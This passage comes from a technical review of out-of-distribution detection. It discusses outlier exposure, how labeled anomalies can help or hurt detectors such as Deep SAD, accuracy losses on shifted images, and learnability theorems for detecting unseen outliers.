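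The auxiliary data still had some use. A simple network that learned to separate the ID data from the same outliers missed only about 13% of near outliers on both archives when the detector measured distances between features instead of using the MSP. But HyperTF did at least as well without auxiliary outliers, so much of that success may come from the features and the distance score.

Comparing HyperTF with and without auxiliary outliers is the fairest way to see what they add. On UEA, the share of near outliers that passed fell from 6.05% to 4.94% after training on far outliers, a modest gain on an unseen group. Training on near outliers instead raised the share of far outliers that passed, from 3.30% to 4.21%. Lack of variety is a likely cause, since the near group offers fewer datasets to train on, and mixing ID recordings with the outliers to add variety lowered the share to 3.03%. Auxiliary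 outliers also hurt performance on the ordinary task, lowering HyperTF's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 82.53% to 79.14% on UCR.

The benchmark's preprocessing could make transfer look better than it is. Recordings differ in length and number of channels, so Lunardi and colleagues resample every outlier to the length of the ID recordings and drop or duplicate channels to match. A detector could easily learn to identify outliers by their duplicated channels, which near and far outliers could share even though they measure different things. This problem applies only to UEA, the archive on which the auxiliary data had the larger effects.

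### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

A recent experiment on plant disease seems at first to contradict the one with cups and skyscrapers. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to label photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them. The test outliers were photographs of cars, textures and flowers.

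| Method (AUROC) | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| A separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| OE | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| An explicit outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to keep the energy scores of in-distribution images below one limit and those of outliers above another. It clearly beat outlier exposure on flowers, which Shah considers the most important test set in practice because flowers look most like leaves. Training with an explicit outlier class gave almost perfect results on every test set.

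These test outliers may not have been of a kind absent from the auxiliary data. They come from different datasets than the auxiliary images, and Shah describes the two as disjoint but reports no check for shared classes. ImageNet-O is varied enough that it may include some vehicles or flowers.

The network trained with OE and the one with an outlier class also differed in ways unrelated to how they used the outliers. OE started from a finished leaf classifier and trained at a much lower learning rate, while the outlier-class network started from general ImageNet weights. The outlier-class network also used separate yes-or-no outputs, which raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% even without outliers. OE reached only 82.6%. The size of OE's gain on flowers is also unclear, because the paper gives the MSP baseline as 41.5% in its results table and 58% in its text.

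The uniformity of the ID data helps explain the near-perfect scores. Every known image is a photograph of an apple leaf from the same dataset, and every outlier comes from somewhere else, so a network could do very well by learning to recognize that one sort of photograph. Li and colleagues' network could not do this, because its known classes, training outliers and test outliers all came from CIFAR-100. Shah mentions that a deployed system would meet leaves from other crops. These would be a much harder test, especially if photographed in the same orchard.

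### When known anomalies make detection worse

An unsuitable set of outliers can do considerable harm, although in most of the experiments so far it only failed to help. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this harm for detectors that learn a single normal class, comparing training with and without some labeled anomalies.

They fix the false-alarm rate and compare how many anomalies each detector catches. Let s be a detector trained on normal data only and s′ one that also trained on labeled anomalies. Each gets its own threshold, set so that it flags 5% of normal inputs. The relative scoring bias is

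ξ(s, s′) = recall of s′ − recall of s

where recall is the share of anomalies that a detector catches. A positive value means that the labeled anomalies helped and a negative value that they hurt. If s catches 92% of boots and s′ catches 29%, the relative scoring bias on boots is −63 percentage points. The value can be positive for one type of anomaly and negative for another, so it is most informative when worked out for each type separately.

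Ye and colleagues tested six models, two of which were trained only on normal data. One of these, Deep SVDD, pulls normal inputs toward a central point in feature space and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The other, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs and scores new inputs by how badly it reconstructs them. The remaining four models were versions of these two that also used labeled anomalies. The three datasets were small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite measurements of soil and crops (StatLog), and recordings of mobile-network radio signals with and without attacks.

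In the clothing tests, tops were the normal class, with 6,000 training images. The labeled anomalies were 600 images of shirts, 600 of sneakers, or a mixture of both. The table gives recall at the fixed false-alarm rate, averaged over 100 runs. The first results column is for Deep SVDD, and the others are for Deep SAD, the version of Deep SVDD that also trains on labeled anomalies.

| Test anomaly | No anomalies in training | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
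|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops, the normal class. Training on shirts as labeled anomalies greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which were unseen but look like shirts. It also severely worsened detection of boots and sneakers, which look like neither shirts nor tops and had been among the easiest anomalies to detect. Training on sneakers improved detection of other footwear and bags, and left the remaining classes almost unchanged. The harm thus came mostly from training on anomalies that resembled the normal data.

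The same pattern was starker in the radio signals. After training on one type of narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught 93% of another narrowband type, up from almost none, but its recall on the two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. After training on a wideband attack instead, it caught nearly all wideband attacks, but its recall on narrowband ones stayed at 6% or below, about the same as before.

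Ye and colleagues describe the trends as similar across all six models and all three datasets, and their figures mostly support this, with a few exceptions. On the satellite data, the autoencoder and its two variants detected most anomalies so poorly that training on labeled anomalies resembling the normal soil had little effect, and detection of the more distant types did not fall. Another variant of Deep SVDD became worse at detecting trousers after training on sneakers, with recall dropping from 32% to 11%, so training on dissimilar anomalies can sometimes do harm.

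### Why anomalies close to the normal class have the larger effect

Deep SAD's training loss offers a plausible explanation. As Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnoOnly*, write it, the loss has one term for normal inputs and one for labeled anomalies, plus a standard penalty on large weights:

loss = sum of d² over normal inputs + sum of 1/d² over labeled anomalies

where d is an input's distance from the centre. An anomaly at a distance of 2 adds only 0.25 to the loss, while one at a distance of 0.5 adds 4. Anomalies that the network already places far away therefore have little influence on training.

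Before training on anomalies, Deep SVDD caught 55% of sneakers but only 9% of shirts, so it presumably placed many more shirts than sneakers close to the centre. Pushing the shirts away while keeping tops in place requires a large change to the features. The network has to emphasize whatever distinguishes a shirt from a top, and nothing in the loss preserves the features that previously distinguished boots. Ye and colleagues similarly suggest that, in general, anomalies close to the normal data change the scoring function more.

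Confusing outliers have more influence in OE too, because its gradient is larger for an outlier on which the classifier is confident than for one on which its predictions are already nearly uniform. Outliers close to the known classes can still help OE. The images that Mukhoti and colleagues generated to look like CIFAR-100 improved detection of both Tiny ImageNet and house numbers. Those images imitated a hundred classes, whereas Ye and colleagues' shirts were a single kind of anomaly, so the harm from the shirts may be due as much to their lack of variety as to their closeness to the known classes.

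### One kind of anomaly or two

The last column of the clothing table shows roughly what a second kind of anomaly adds. Seven of the nine test classes never appeared among the labeled anomalies. Average recall on those seven was about 35% with no anomalies in training, 44% with shirts, 50% with sneakers and 66% with both. Adding sneakers to the shirts reversed most of the losses that shirts alone had caused and kept the gains on pullovers and coats. Even when sneakers made up only a tenth of the labeled anomalies, the detector caught nearly all sneakers at test time.

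Recall on trousers was still only 5%, compared with 32% for the detector that had seen no anomalies. Ye and colleagues attribute this to trousers being relatively unlike both shirts and sneakers, but their measure of similarity, the pixel-by-pixel distance between images, doesn't fully support that explanation. By that measure, trousers are slightly closer to shirts (0.06) than boots are to sneakers (0.07), yet the same detector caught 95% of boots. Boots were easy to detect to begin with, which may account for some of the difference, but pixel distance would be an unreliable way to predict which unseen anomalies a detector will miss.

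A benchmark that reports only average recall could hide this kind of harm. Training on shirts raised average recall on the seven unseen classes from 35% to 44%, but in the same run the detector went from catching nearly all boots to missing most of them.

Labeled anomalies are usually rare, so some methods show each one to the network many times to balance them against the normal data. Zhou and colleagues warn that this makes the network overfit to the anomalies it has seen and weakens its detection of unseen types. They propose dropping the loss on normal data and keeping only the loss on anomalies. The normal data then influence training indirectly, through a step that rescales the features in each batch using their mean and spread.

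### Estimating the harm in advance

It would be useful to know before deployment whether a set of labeled anomalies will help or hurt. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on how many validation examples are enough to estimate the relative scoring bias, provided that the distributions of scores are reasonably smooth. For a given level of confidence, the number grows in proportion to

1 / (α² × ε²)

where α is the share of anomalies among the examples and ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and having 1% anomalies instead of 10% takes about a hundred times as many.

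With 10% anomalies, the full bound requires more than 1.2 million examples to guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound is probably very loose, because in simulations with at most 10,000 examples, the estimates became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

The larger problem is that the proof assumes the validation anomalies come from the same distribution as the anomalies the detector will encounter in use. A validation set of pullovers and coats would have shown a large benefit from training on shirts, but adding more pullovers would not have revealed the drop in performance on boots.

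## Known classes in changed conditions

Outlier exposure can also affect a classifier's predictions on known classes. A blurred photograph of a dog, like the auxiliary outliers, differs from the training photographs, so a network trained to be less confident on unfamiliar pictures may also be less confident on the blurred dog.

### Flagging a changed input or coping with it

Under covariate shift, such as blur in a photo of a dog, a user might want the classifier to flag the photo as unusual or to answer "dog" without a flag. The answer is more useful if the blur is mild, but a flag is better than a guess if the blur is so heavy that the animal could be a dog or a sheep.

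Scans from a new hospital raise the same choice. If the new scanner only makes images slightly darker, doctors will want the classifier to read them as before, and flagging every scan would make the system useless there. But if an implant hides the relevant tissue, the patient is still either healthy or ill, and the image no longer shows which. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging such cases. It describes covariate shifts as a continuum, from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them.

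Benchmarks differ on whether covariate-shifted images of known classes count as ID or OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that the first detection paper to consider covariate shift, from 2020, counted every shifted image as OOD, while later benchmarks counted every one as ID. A third approach, failure detection, counts a shifted image as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly, so a detector isn't penalized for rejecting an image that the classifier would have got wrong. This is closer to what most users want, but it makes classifiers hard to compare, because which images count as ID depends on each classifier's mistakes.

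The same OE result can be a success or a failure, depending on whether known classes in changed conditions count as ID or OOD. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 blurred images of dogs before OE and 600 after it. OE has tripled the detection rate if these images count as OOD, or the false-alarm rate if they count as ID.

Neither count measures whether the classifier still labels the dogs correctly. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector flagged most images in one radar collection as outliers, yet the classifier labelled them with high accuracy. A second collection had fewer flagged images and lower accuracy. That classifier did not use OE, but the example shows that outlier flags can be poor predictors of classification errors.

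### The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, either in the ordinary way or with OE, using TIN-597 as the auxiliary outliers and a weight of 0.5 on the outlier term. They averaged the results over three random seeds and tested both kinds of network on three shifted versions of the known classes:

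- **STL-10** is a separate collection of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues left out its tenth class, monkeys.
- **CINIC-10** has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but draws on additional images.
- **CIFAR-10-C** consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression.

Li and colleagues report that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted images by over 10%. They also report a significant drop on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but other tests with the same auxiliary set showed only a small one. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 95.06% to 94.63% in OpenOOD v1.5.

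Li and colleagues blame the training objective, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. The in-distribution term trains the network to be confident on clean pictures of dogs, but no term does this for blurred ones, so the network can become uncertain about them too.

Lower confidence alone would not cause mistakes, since a classifier that gives "dog" 12% and every other class less than 10% still classifies a dog correctly. But it does make the prediction easier to change. If OE shrinks the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits from 2 to 0.1, a small disturbance from noise or blur is enough to reverse their order.

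The source of the images may also have contributed. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so a network that had partly learned to treat ImageNet photographs as outliers would do badly on them. This can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10.

### The same loss under added noise

Zhang, Feng and colleagues found a similar loss a year earlier in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024). They added Gaussian noise to the in-distribution test images and compared classifiers trained with and without outlier exposure. ImageNet-RC is a shrunken version of ImageNet-1K. The last column gives the share of outliers from new classes that pass as in-distribution when 95% of ordinary in-distribution images pass.

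| Known classes | Auxiliary outliers | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | Outliers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.94% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.99% | 55.95% | 74.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.15% | 46.25% | 26.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.21% | 45.48% | 22.29% |
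| ImageNet, 200 classes | None | 85.15% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | The other 800 | 84.92% | 74.75% | 53.62% |

On both CIFAR datasets, outlier exposure greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy images by between 7 and 15 points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a point, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the problem.

Many papers check performance on known classes only with ordinary test images. Shen and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on mixtures of known images and outliers kept 94.98% accuracy on them. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trained an object detector for traffic scenes with an added outlier class, and its overall average precision stayed within two points of the baseline. The largest losses were on classes with few training examples,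 such as bicycles (35.8 to 32.3) and trailers (16.6 to 13.4). For a system that has to work in rain and snow, a comparison on shifted scenes would matter more.

For CIFAR-10, using ImageNet-RC as auxiliary data reduced accuracy about twice as much as using TIN-597. One possible reason is that ImageNet-1K contains many dogs, cats and trucks, which the filtering for TIN-597 removed. With ImageNet-RC, the network may have had to distinguish known dogs from "outlier" dogs by fine details of image quality, which noise would destroy. But the two sets did about equally badly for CIFAR-100, so this is at most part of the explanation.

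The classifier of 200 ImageNet classes lost almost no accuracy with outlier exposure (OE), making it the clearest exception to the accuracy loss. But OE also improved its detection by less than five points. Perhaps OE changed that network too little to help or harm it much.

### How much weight the outliers need

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on the outlier term, for a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary data.

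| λ | Error on noisy images | Outliers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |

The error rates are lower than those in the paper's main comparison, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. Nearly all the improvement in detection came with the smallest weight λ. When λ was raised a thousandfold, to the value that Li and colleagues and the original OE paper used for images, the model detected fewer than three more outliers per hundred and its error rate rose by about five percentage points.

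Even the smallest weight caused a four-point loss, so reducing λ lessens the conflict but doesn't remove it. Energy fine-tuning did less harm at a low weight. With λ at 0.001, it cut the share of outliers let through from 20.57% to 13.54%, while the error on noisy images rose only from 9.55% to 10.32%. With λ at 0.1, that error was 24.38%.

### Why uncertainty might spread

Zhang, Feng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the loss. In simplified notation, it is

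error on shifted images ≥ C − √2 × √(OE loss on test outliers − log K) − 2d

Here "error" means the average cross-entropy, C is a constant that depends on the type of network and the data, and log K is the lowest possible OE loss with K classes. As the OE loss approaches log K, the square root shrinks toward zero and the guaranteed minimum error rises.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues define d as the largest amount by which any two networks of the given type can differ more on shifted images than on outliers. They measure the difference between two networks by the total variation distance between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the uniform prediction is about 0.47.

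Suppose a ten-class network's predictions on outliers are on average 0.1 away from uniform, and d is also 0.1. On shifted images, its predictions can differ from those of a network that always predicts uniformly by at most 0.2 on average, so its average MSP there cannot exceed 0.3. Its confidence on blurred dogs must be low because the predictions of a network of this type cannot differ much between those images and outliers.

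The argument depends on d being small. Zhang, Feng and colleagues defend this by noting that outliers are extremely diverse and that some look much like known classes. But d is a worst case over every pair of networks, and a flexible network can probably tell many outliers from blurred dogs. If d is large, the theorem rules out very little. The theorem also concerns cross-entropy, which rises whenever confidence in the correct class falls, even if the classifier's answer stays the same. It therefore supports the idea that uncertainty can spread from outliers to known classes in changed conditions, but doesn't prove that accuracy must fall.

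### Separating the outlier signal from the class probabilities

If uniform predictions are the cause, a network that signals unfamiliarity in some other way should avoid the loss. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this with decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL). The network's output defines a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities instead of a single set. The distributions with parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both have average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second is much more spread out.

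DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier to increase this spread on auxiliary outliers, while penalizing changes to the average probabilities. The detector then uses the spread as its outlier score. With TIN-597 as the auxiliary data, the CIFAR-10 classifier missed 6.87% of outliers. Its accuracy on noisy images was 87.93%, about the same as without outlier training, so training on outliers doesn't have to reduce accuracy under noise.

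Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary OE worked less well. With ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary data, accuracy on noisy images recovered from 72.57% to 87.41%, but the share of outliers let through rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. OE lowers the MSP by changing the class probabilities, and the penalty counteracts that change.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

Given a blurred photo of a dog, a user wants the classifier to label it correctly and the detector not to flag it. Full-spectrum evaluation tests the second requirement by adding shifted images of known classes to the ID test set. The outliers stay the same, but the detector must score them as more unusual than both the ordinary and the shifted ID images.

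Suppose half the ID images are shifted, and a detector separates new classes from the ordinary half with an AUROC of 90% and from the shifted half with an AUROC of 60%. Its full-spectrum AUROC, which covers both halves, is 75%. The detector still separates new classes from ordinary images as well as before, but it often treats a change in conditions as a new class.

For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 takes its shifted images from ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). With these images included, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10%. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are likely to flag shifted images of known classes as OOD.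 The comparison included no OE model because the benchmark has no auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-1K.

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports scores for OE on the 200-class version, alongside those for its own method, SONA. The accuracy column covers the full-spectrum ID images.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Accuracy |
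|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.35% | 66.11% | 43.92% |
| OE | 56.58% | 60.80% | 44.29% |
| OE with mixed images | 52.06% | 60.66% | 44.36% |
| SONA | 58.22% | 70.69% | 44.52% |

OE did not lower accuracy here, which matches the result of the noise test on 200 ImageNet classes. So in this setting, two separate papers did not find the accuracy loss seen on CIFAR.

Detection was poor with or without OE. A near AUROC of 57% is not far above guessing, and it includes the ordinary ID images, which are much easier to separate from new classes, so the score for the shifted images alone must be lower. These detectors give a drawing of a known animal about the same score as a photograph of an unknown one.

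OE scored about five points lower than plain MSP on far outliers, compared with about one point lower in the standard benchmark. It scored lower on all three far test sets, and the largest drop was on iNaturalist plants, from 70.42% to 61.08%. Both versions of the benchmark use the same outliers, so the wider gap suggests that OE made shifted images of known classes look more like outliers. The classifier labelled those images as accurately as before, but a system that withholds flagged answers would withhold more correct ones.

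### Outliers that share the known images' conditions

SONA also trains with an OE loss, but on different outliers. It adds noise to an ID training image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise while replacing the known object with one from another class. The rest of the image is meant to stay unchanged. Conditions such as background and style then can't separate the ID images from the outliers, so the network has to rely on the object. SONA's far AUROC was almost ten points higher than that of OE with real photographs, and it also beat plain MSP. The scores are still low, but the gain suggests that part of OE's problem with shifted images comes from auxiliary outliers that differ from the known classes in too many ways.

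Outliers given as words also avoid the problem, since a class name has no blur or drawing style. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) used outlier class names suggested by a language model and tested detection with sketches and corrupted photographs as the ID data. It reported more robust detection than the other methods it compared, but did not measure classification accuracy.

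Altering the ID training images may also help. AugMix blends each training image with distorted versions of itself. On ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, it raised MSP's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 60.79% to 63.14% and accuracy on the full-spectrum ID images from 54.35% to 57.46%. With SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored template for each class, the AUROC rose from 61.21% to 69.66%. Combining AugMix with OE would be a natural next test, because it would train the network to make confident predictions on altered images of known classes and uncertain ones on outliers.

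## What learnability theory says about detecting unseen outliers

The experiments so far tested particular networks on particular datasets. Learnability theory studies whether any training algorithm could guarantee good detection of outliers that were absent from its training data. The theorems below concern learners that train on ID data alone, so they are not about OE. But they show what ID data can't provide, and so what auxiliary outliers or assumptions about the outliers would have to supply.

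### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out most of the definitions in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. A domain space is the set of domains that a detector must be able to handle. It could contain a single pair, such as CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, or every possible pair. The learner is given the domain space but not told which pair it will face.

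Let α be the share of outliers among the test inputs. If the detector only has to accept or flag each input, its risk is its overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs flagged) + α × (share of outliers accepted)

A detector that flags 5% of ID inputs and accepts 20% of outliers has a risk of 6.5% when one input in ten is an outlier. Fang and colleagues also include mistakes among the known classes in the risk, but these matter little for the arguments below.

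Detection is learnable in a domain space if a single algorithm satisfies

(expected risk after n ID samples) − (lowest risk of any detector in the class) ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the space, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The class is the set of detectors that the algorithm can choose from, such as everything a given network can compute with different weights.

The "for every pair" requirement is demanding because two pairs with the same ID distribution produce the same training data, however much their outliers differ, so the learner must return a detector that does well on both. The ID samples also contain no information about α. The impossibility proofs all rely on this missing information.

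### When ID data and outliers overlap

Suppose every image from both the ID and OOD distributions is the same picture. The training data are n copies of that picture, and the learner only has to decide whether to accept it or flag it as an outlier. If 10% of test inputs are outliers, accepting has a risk of 0.1 and flagging a risk of 0.9. If 90% are outliers, the two risks swap.

Let q be the probability that the learner accepts. Its expected risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by 0.8 × (1 − q) when outliers are rare, and by 0.8 × q when they are common. These amounts add to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more, and extra samples don't lower that bound.

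Fang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure makes detection unlearnable in the space of all pairs, for any class with at least two detectors that flag different inputs. Their proof uses a general test. If detection is learnable, the lowest achievable risk must change with α in a straight line:

lowest risk at α = (1 − α) × (lowest error on ID inputs) + α × (lowest error on outliers)

In the one-picture example, each error on the right can be zero, but with a different detector: one that accepts everything and one that flags everything. The line is then zero for every α, but the lowest risk at α = 0.5 is 0.5.

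AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap between the ID data and the outliers can still limit it. Suppose the ID data consist of two pictures, a and b, in equal shares, and the outliers are either always a or always b. A detector that ranks the outlier picture as more unusual has an AUROC of 75%, while one that ranks the other picture as more unusual has 25%. The learner has no information about which picture is the outlier, so its AUROC averages 50% over the two cases.

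The result matters less if the overlap is small. If only 1% of ID inputs and 1% of outliers fall in the overlap, a wrong decision there adds at most about one percentage point to the risk. "Not learnable" means that the learner can't get arbitrarily close to the best detector, but it may still find a useful one.

Overlap also does less harm if the learner knows α, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In the one-picture example, a learner that knew outliers were rare would accept the picture. It would still be wrong about every outlier, but no detector could do better.

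### Separated distributions and a limited class of detectors

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable even if we consider only pairs in which the ID data and the outliers never overlap.

A small example shows why. Suppose inputs are numbers on a line and each detector in the class accepts a single interval. The ID data are 1 and 3 in equal shares, and every outlier is 2. Any interval that contains both 1 and 3 also contains 2, so no detector in the class is perfect. The best choice depends on how common outliers are:

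| Interval accepted | Risk if 10% are outliers | Risk if 90% are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only the point 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The training data are the same mixture of 1s and 3s in both cases, so the learner has no basis for choosing an interval. Allowing detectors to accept two intervals would solve this problem, but the same difficulty would arise with ID data at 1, 3 and 5 and outliers at 2 and 4.

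The general theorem uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. For single intervals it is two. Detection of separated outliers is not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, the class contains a detector that flags it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension.
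- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension makes a hypothesis class learnable, but here it contributes to the failure. The class can't produce every division of a set of inputs larger than its VC dimension, so for some pairs of ID and outlier distributions it may be unable to separate the two. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because the learner can use labeled examples from both sides to find the best compromise.

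Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes separated detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that threshold the MSP or energy score.

A learner that memorizes its training data shows why finiteness helps. It accepts exactly the inputs it has seen and flags everything else, so it never accepts a separated outlier. If the number of possible inputs is finite, its training data eventually includes nearly all the ID inputs likely to appear. This approach requires a very flexible hypothesis class. When there is only one known class, Fang and colleagues show that the hypothesis class must contain every possible detector except perhaps the one that flags everything.

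Digital images meet the condition because each pixel can take only a limited number of values. But there are about 10^7398 possible 32×32 colour images, and a detector that accepted only exact copies of its training images would be useless. The theorem therefore provides only weak support for detectors in use. It shows that a suitable network and algorithm exist when the number of inputs is finite, but not that ordinary training finds a good detector from a realistic number of images.

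### Restrictions on the domain space that help

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results for smaller domain spaces. In one, the space has a finite number of ID distributions, such as one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, each paired with any number of OOD distributions. When inputs are bounded, detection is learnable in such a space if and only if the class meets a compatibility condition: for each ID distribution, the class must contain a single detector that is nearly optimal on that distribution and on every OOD distribution paired with it.

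In effect, the learner works out which ID distribution it has and then uses the detector suited to it. Someone has to decide in advance which outliers are possible, and the guarantee doesn't cover any kind missing from the list of pairs.

Another result assumes that ID data and outliers together cover a known region fairly evenly. An equal mixture of the two must have a density between 1/b and b throughout the region, for some fixed b. Detection is then learnable if the class of detectors is not too flexible and contains a perfect detector for every such pair of ID and outlier distributions.

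Roughly speaking, any part of the region without ID data must then contain outliers. The learner can look for a detector that accepts the ID samples and as little of the rest of the region as possible. But this is a strong assumption. If the region covers all natural photographs, outliers must occur in every part of it without ID data, so a test set made up only of street scenes would violate the assumption.

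Fang and colleagues conclude that no detection algorithm should be expected to work universally. They leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible, noting that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

The interval example fails because its class of detectors is too limited. Garov and Chaudhuri remove that obstacle by letting the learner return any detector at all. They also take α as known, and distinguish two kinds of learnability:

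- **Uniform learnability** requires a fixed number of samples to be enough for every pair in the space, once someone has chosen the desired accuracy and confidence.
- **Non-uniform learnability** lets the number depend on the pair. The learner can keep drawing samples until it meets its own stopping rule, as long as it eventually stops.

Non-uniform learnability is the easier of the two to achieve, but it still fails if the only assumption is that the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, which roughly means that no input can come from both.

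The proof places the outliers in a gap in the ID distribution that is too small for the samples to reveal. It assumes, for contradiction, that some learner has expected risk at most λ on every pair of ID and outlier distributions with disjoint supports.

1. Give the learner ID samples spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the outliers somewhere else, such as at 2. Suppose it almost always stops within 1,000 samples.
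2. Now choose any point y between 0 and 1. Remove an interval one millionth wide around y from the ID data, and place all the outliers at y. A run of 1,000 samples from the original distribution would miss that interval with a probability of at least 99.9%, so the learner almost always returns the same detector as before.
3. The learner's risk on this new pair is at most λ. It must therefore accept y with a probability of no more than about λ/α.
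4. This holds for every y between 0 and 1. On average, then, the detector accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval and flags the rest.
5. In the original pair, the whole interval was ID data. The learner's risk there is at least (1 − α) × (1 − λ/α), and this can't exceed λ.

Rearranging the last inequality gives λ ≥ α(1 − α). The 1,000 samples are only an example, because we can make the hole narrower for a learner that draws more.

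If half of all inputs are outliers, every learner has an expected risk of at least 25% on some pair. If one in ten is an outlier, the bound is 9%, just below the 10% risk of a detector that accepts every input.

The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the compatibility condition is enough for learnability whenever the class is learnable in ordinary supervised learning. The pairs in the proof need only the class of detectors that accept the whole interval except one point. This class has a VC dimension of one and contains a perfect detector for each pair, but the learner cannot find out which point to leave out.

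### A minimum gap on a line

Detection becomes much easier if every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, which rules out outliers in tiny gaps between ID inputs. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training sample without ever accepting an outlier.

With ID samples at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 and τ = 0.5, the sample at 0.2 makes it safe to accept everything from −0.3 to 0.7. The other two add the intervals from 0.4 to 1.4 and from 1.0 to 2.0, so the full accepted range is −0.3 to 2.0. The detector accepts an input at 1.8, which is 0.3 from the nearest sample, and flags one at 2.3, which is 0.8 away.

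Flagging 2.3 could be a mistake, because the ID data may extend that far even though none of the three samples does. More samples would correct this. A sample at 1.9, for example, would extend the accepted interval to 2.4. As samples fill in the ID region, false alarms become rarer, and the detector still accepts no outliers.

That guarantee fails if a new class lies within τ of the ID data. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly from 0 to 1.6 and a new class is spread evenly from 1.8 to 2.1, a gap of 0.2. The detector above accepts everything up to 2.0, which includes two-thirds of the new class. More data makes this worse. As the ID samples approach 1.6, the accepted interval extends toward 2.1 and covers almost all of the new class.

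A smaller radius of 0.1 would fix this, because the detector could then never accept the new class. But the same three samples would cover only 0.6 of the 1.6 units of ID data, so the detector would flag 62.5% of ID inputs until it had more samples. The learner also can't work out the right radius from ID samples, because they don't show where the new class begins.

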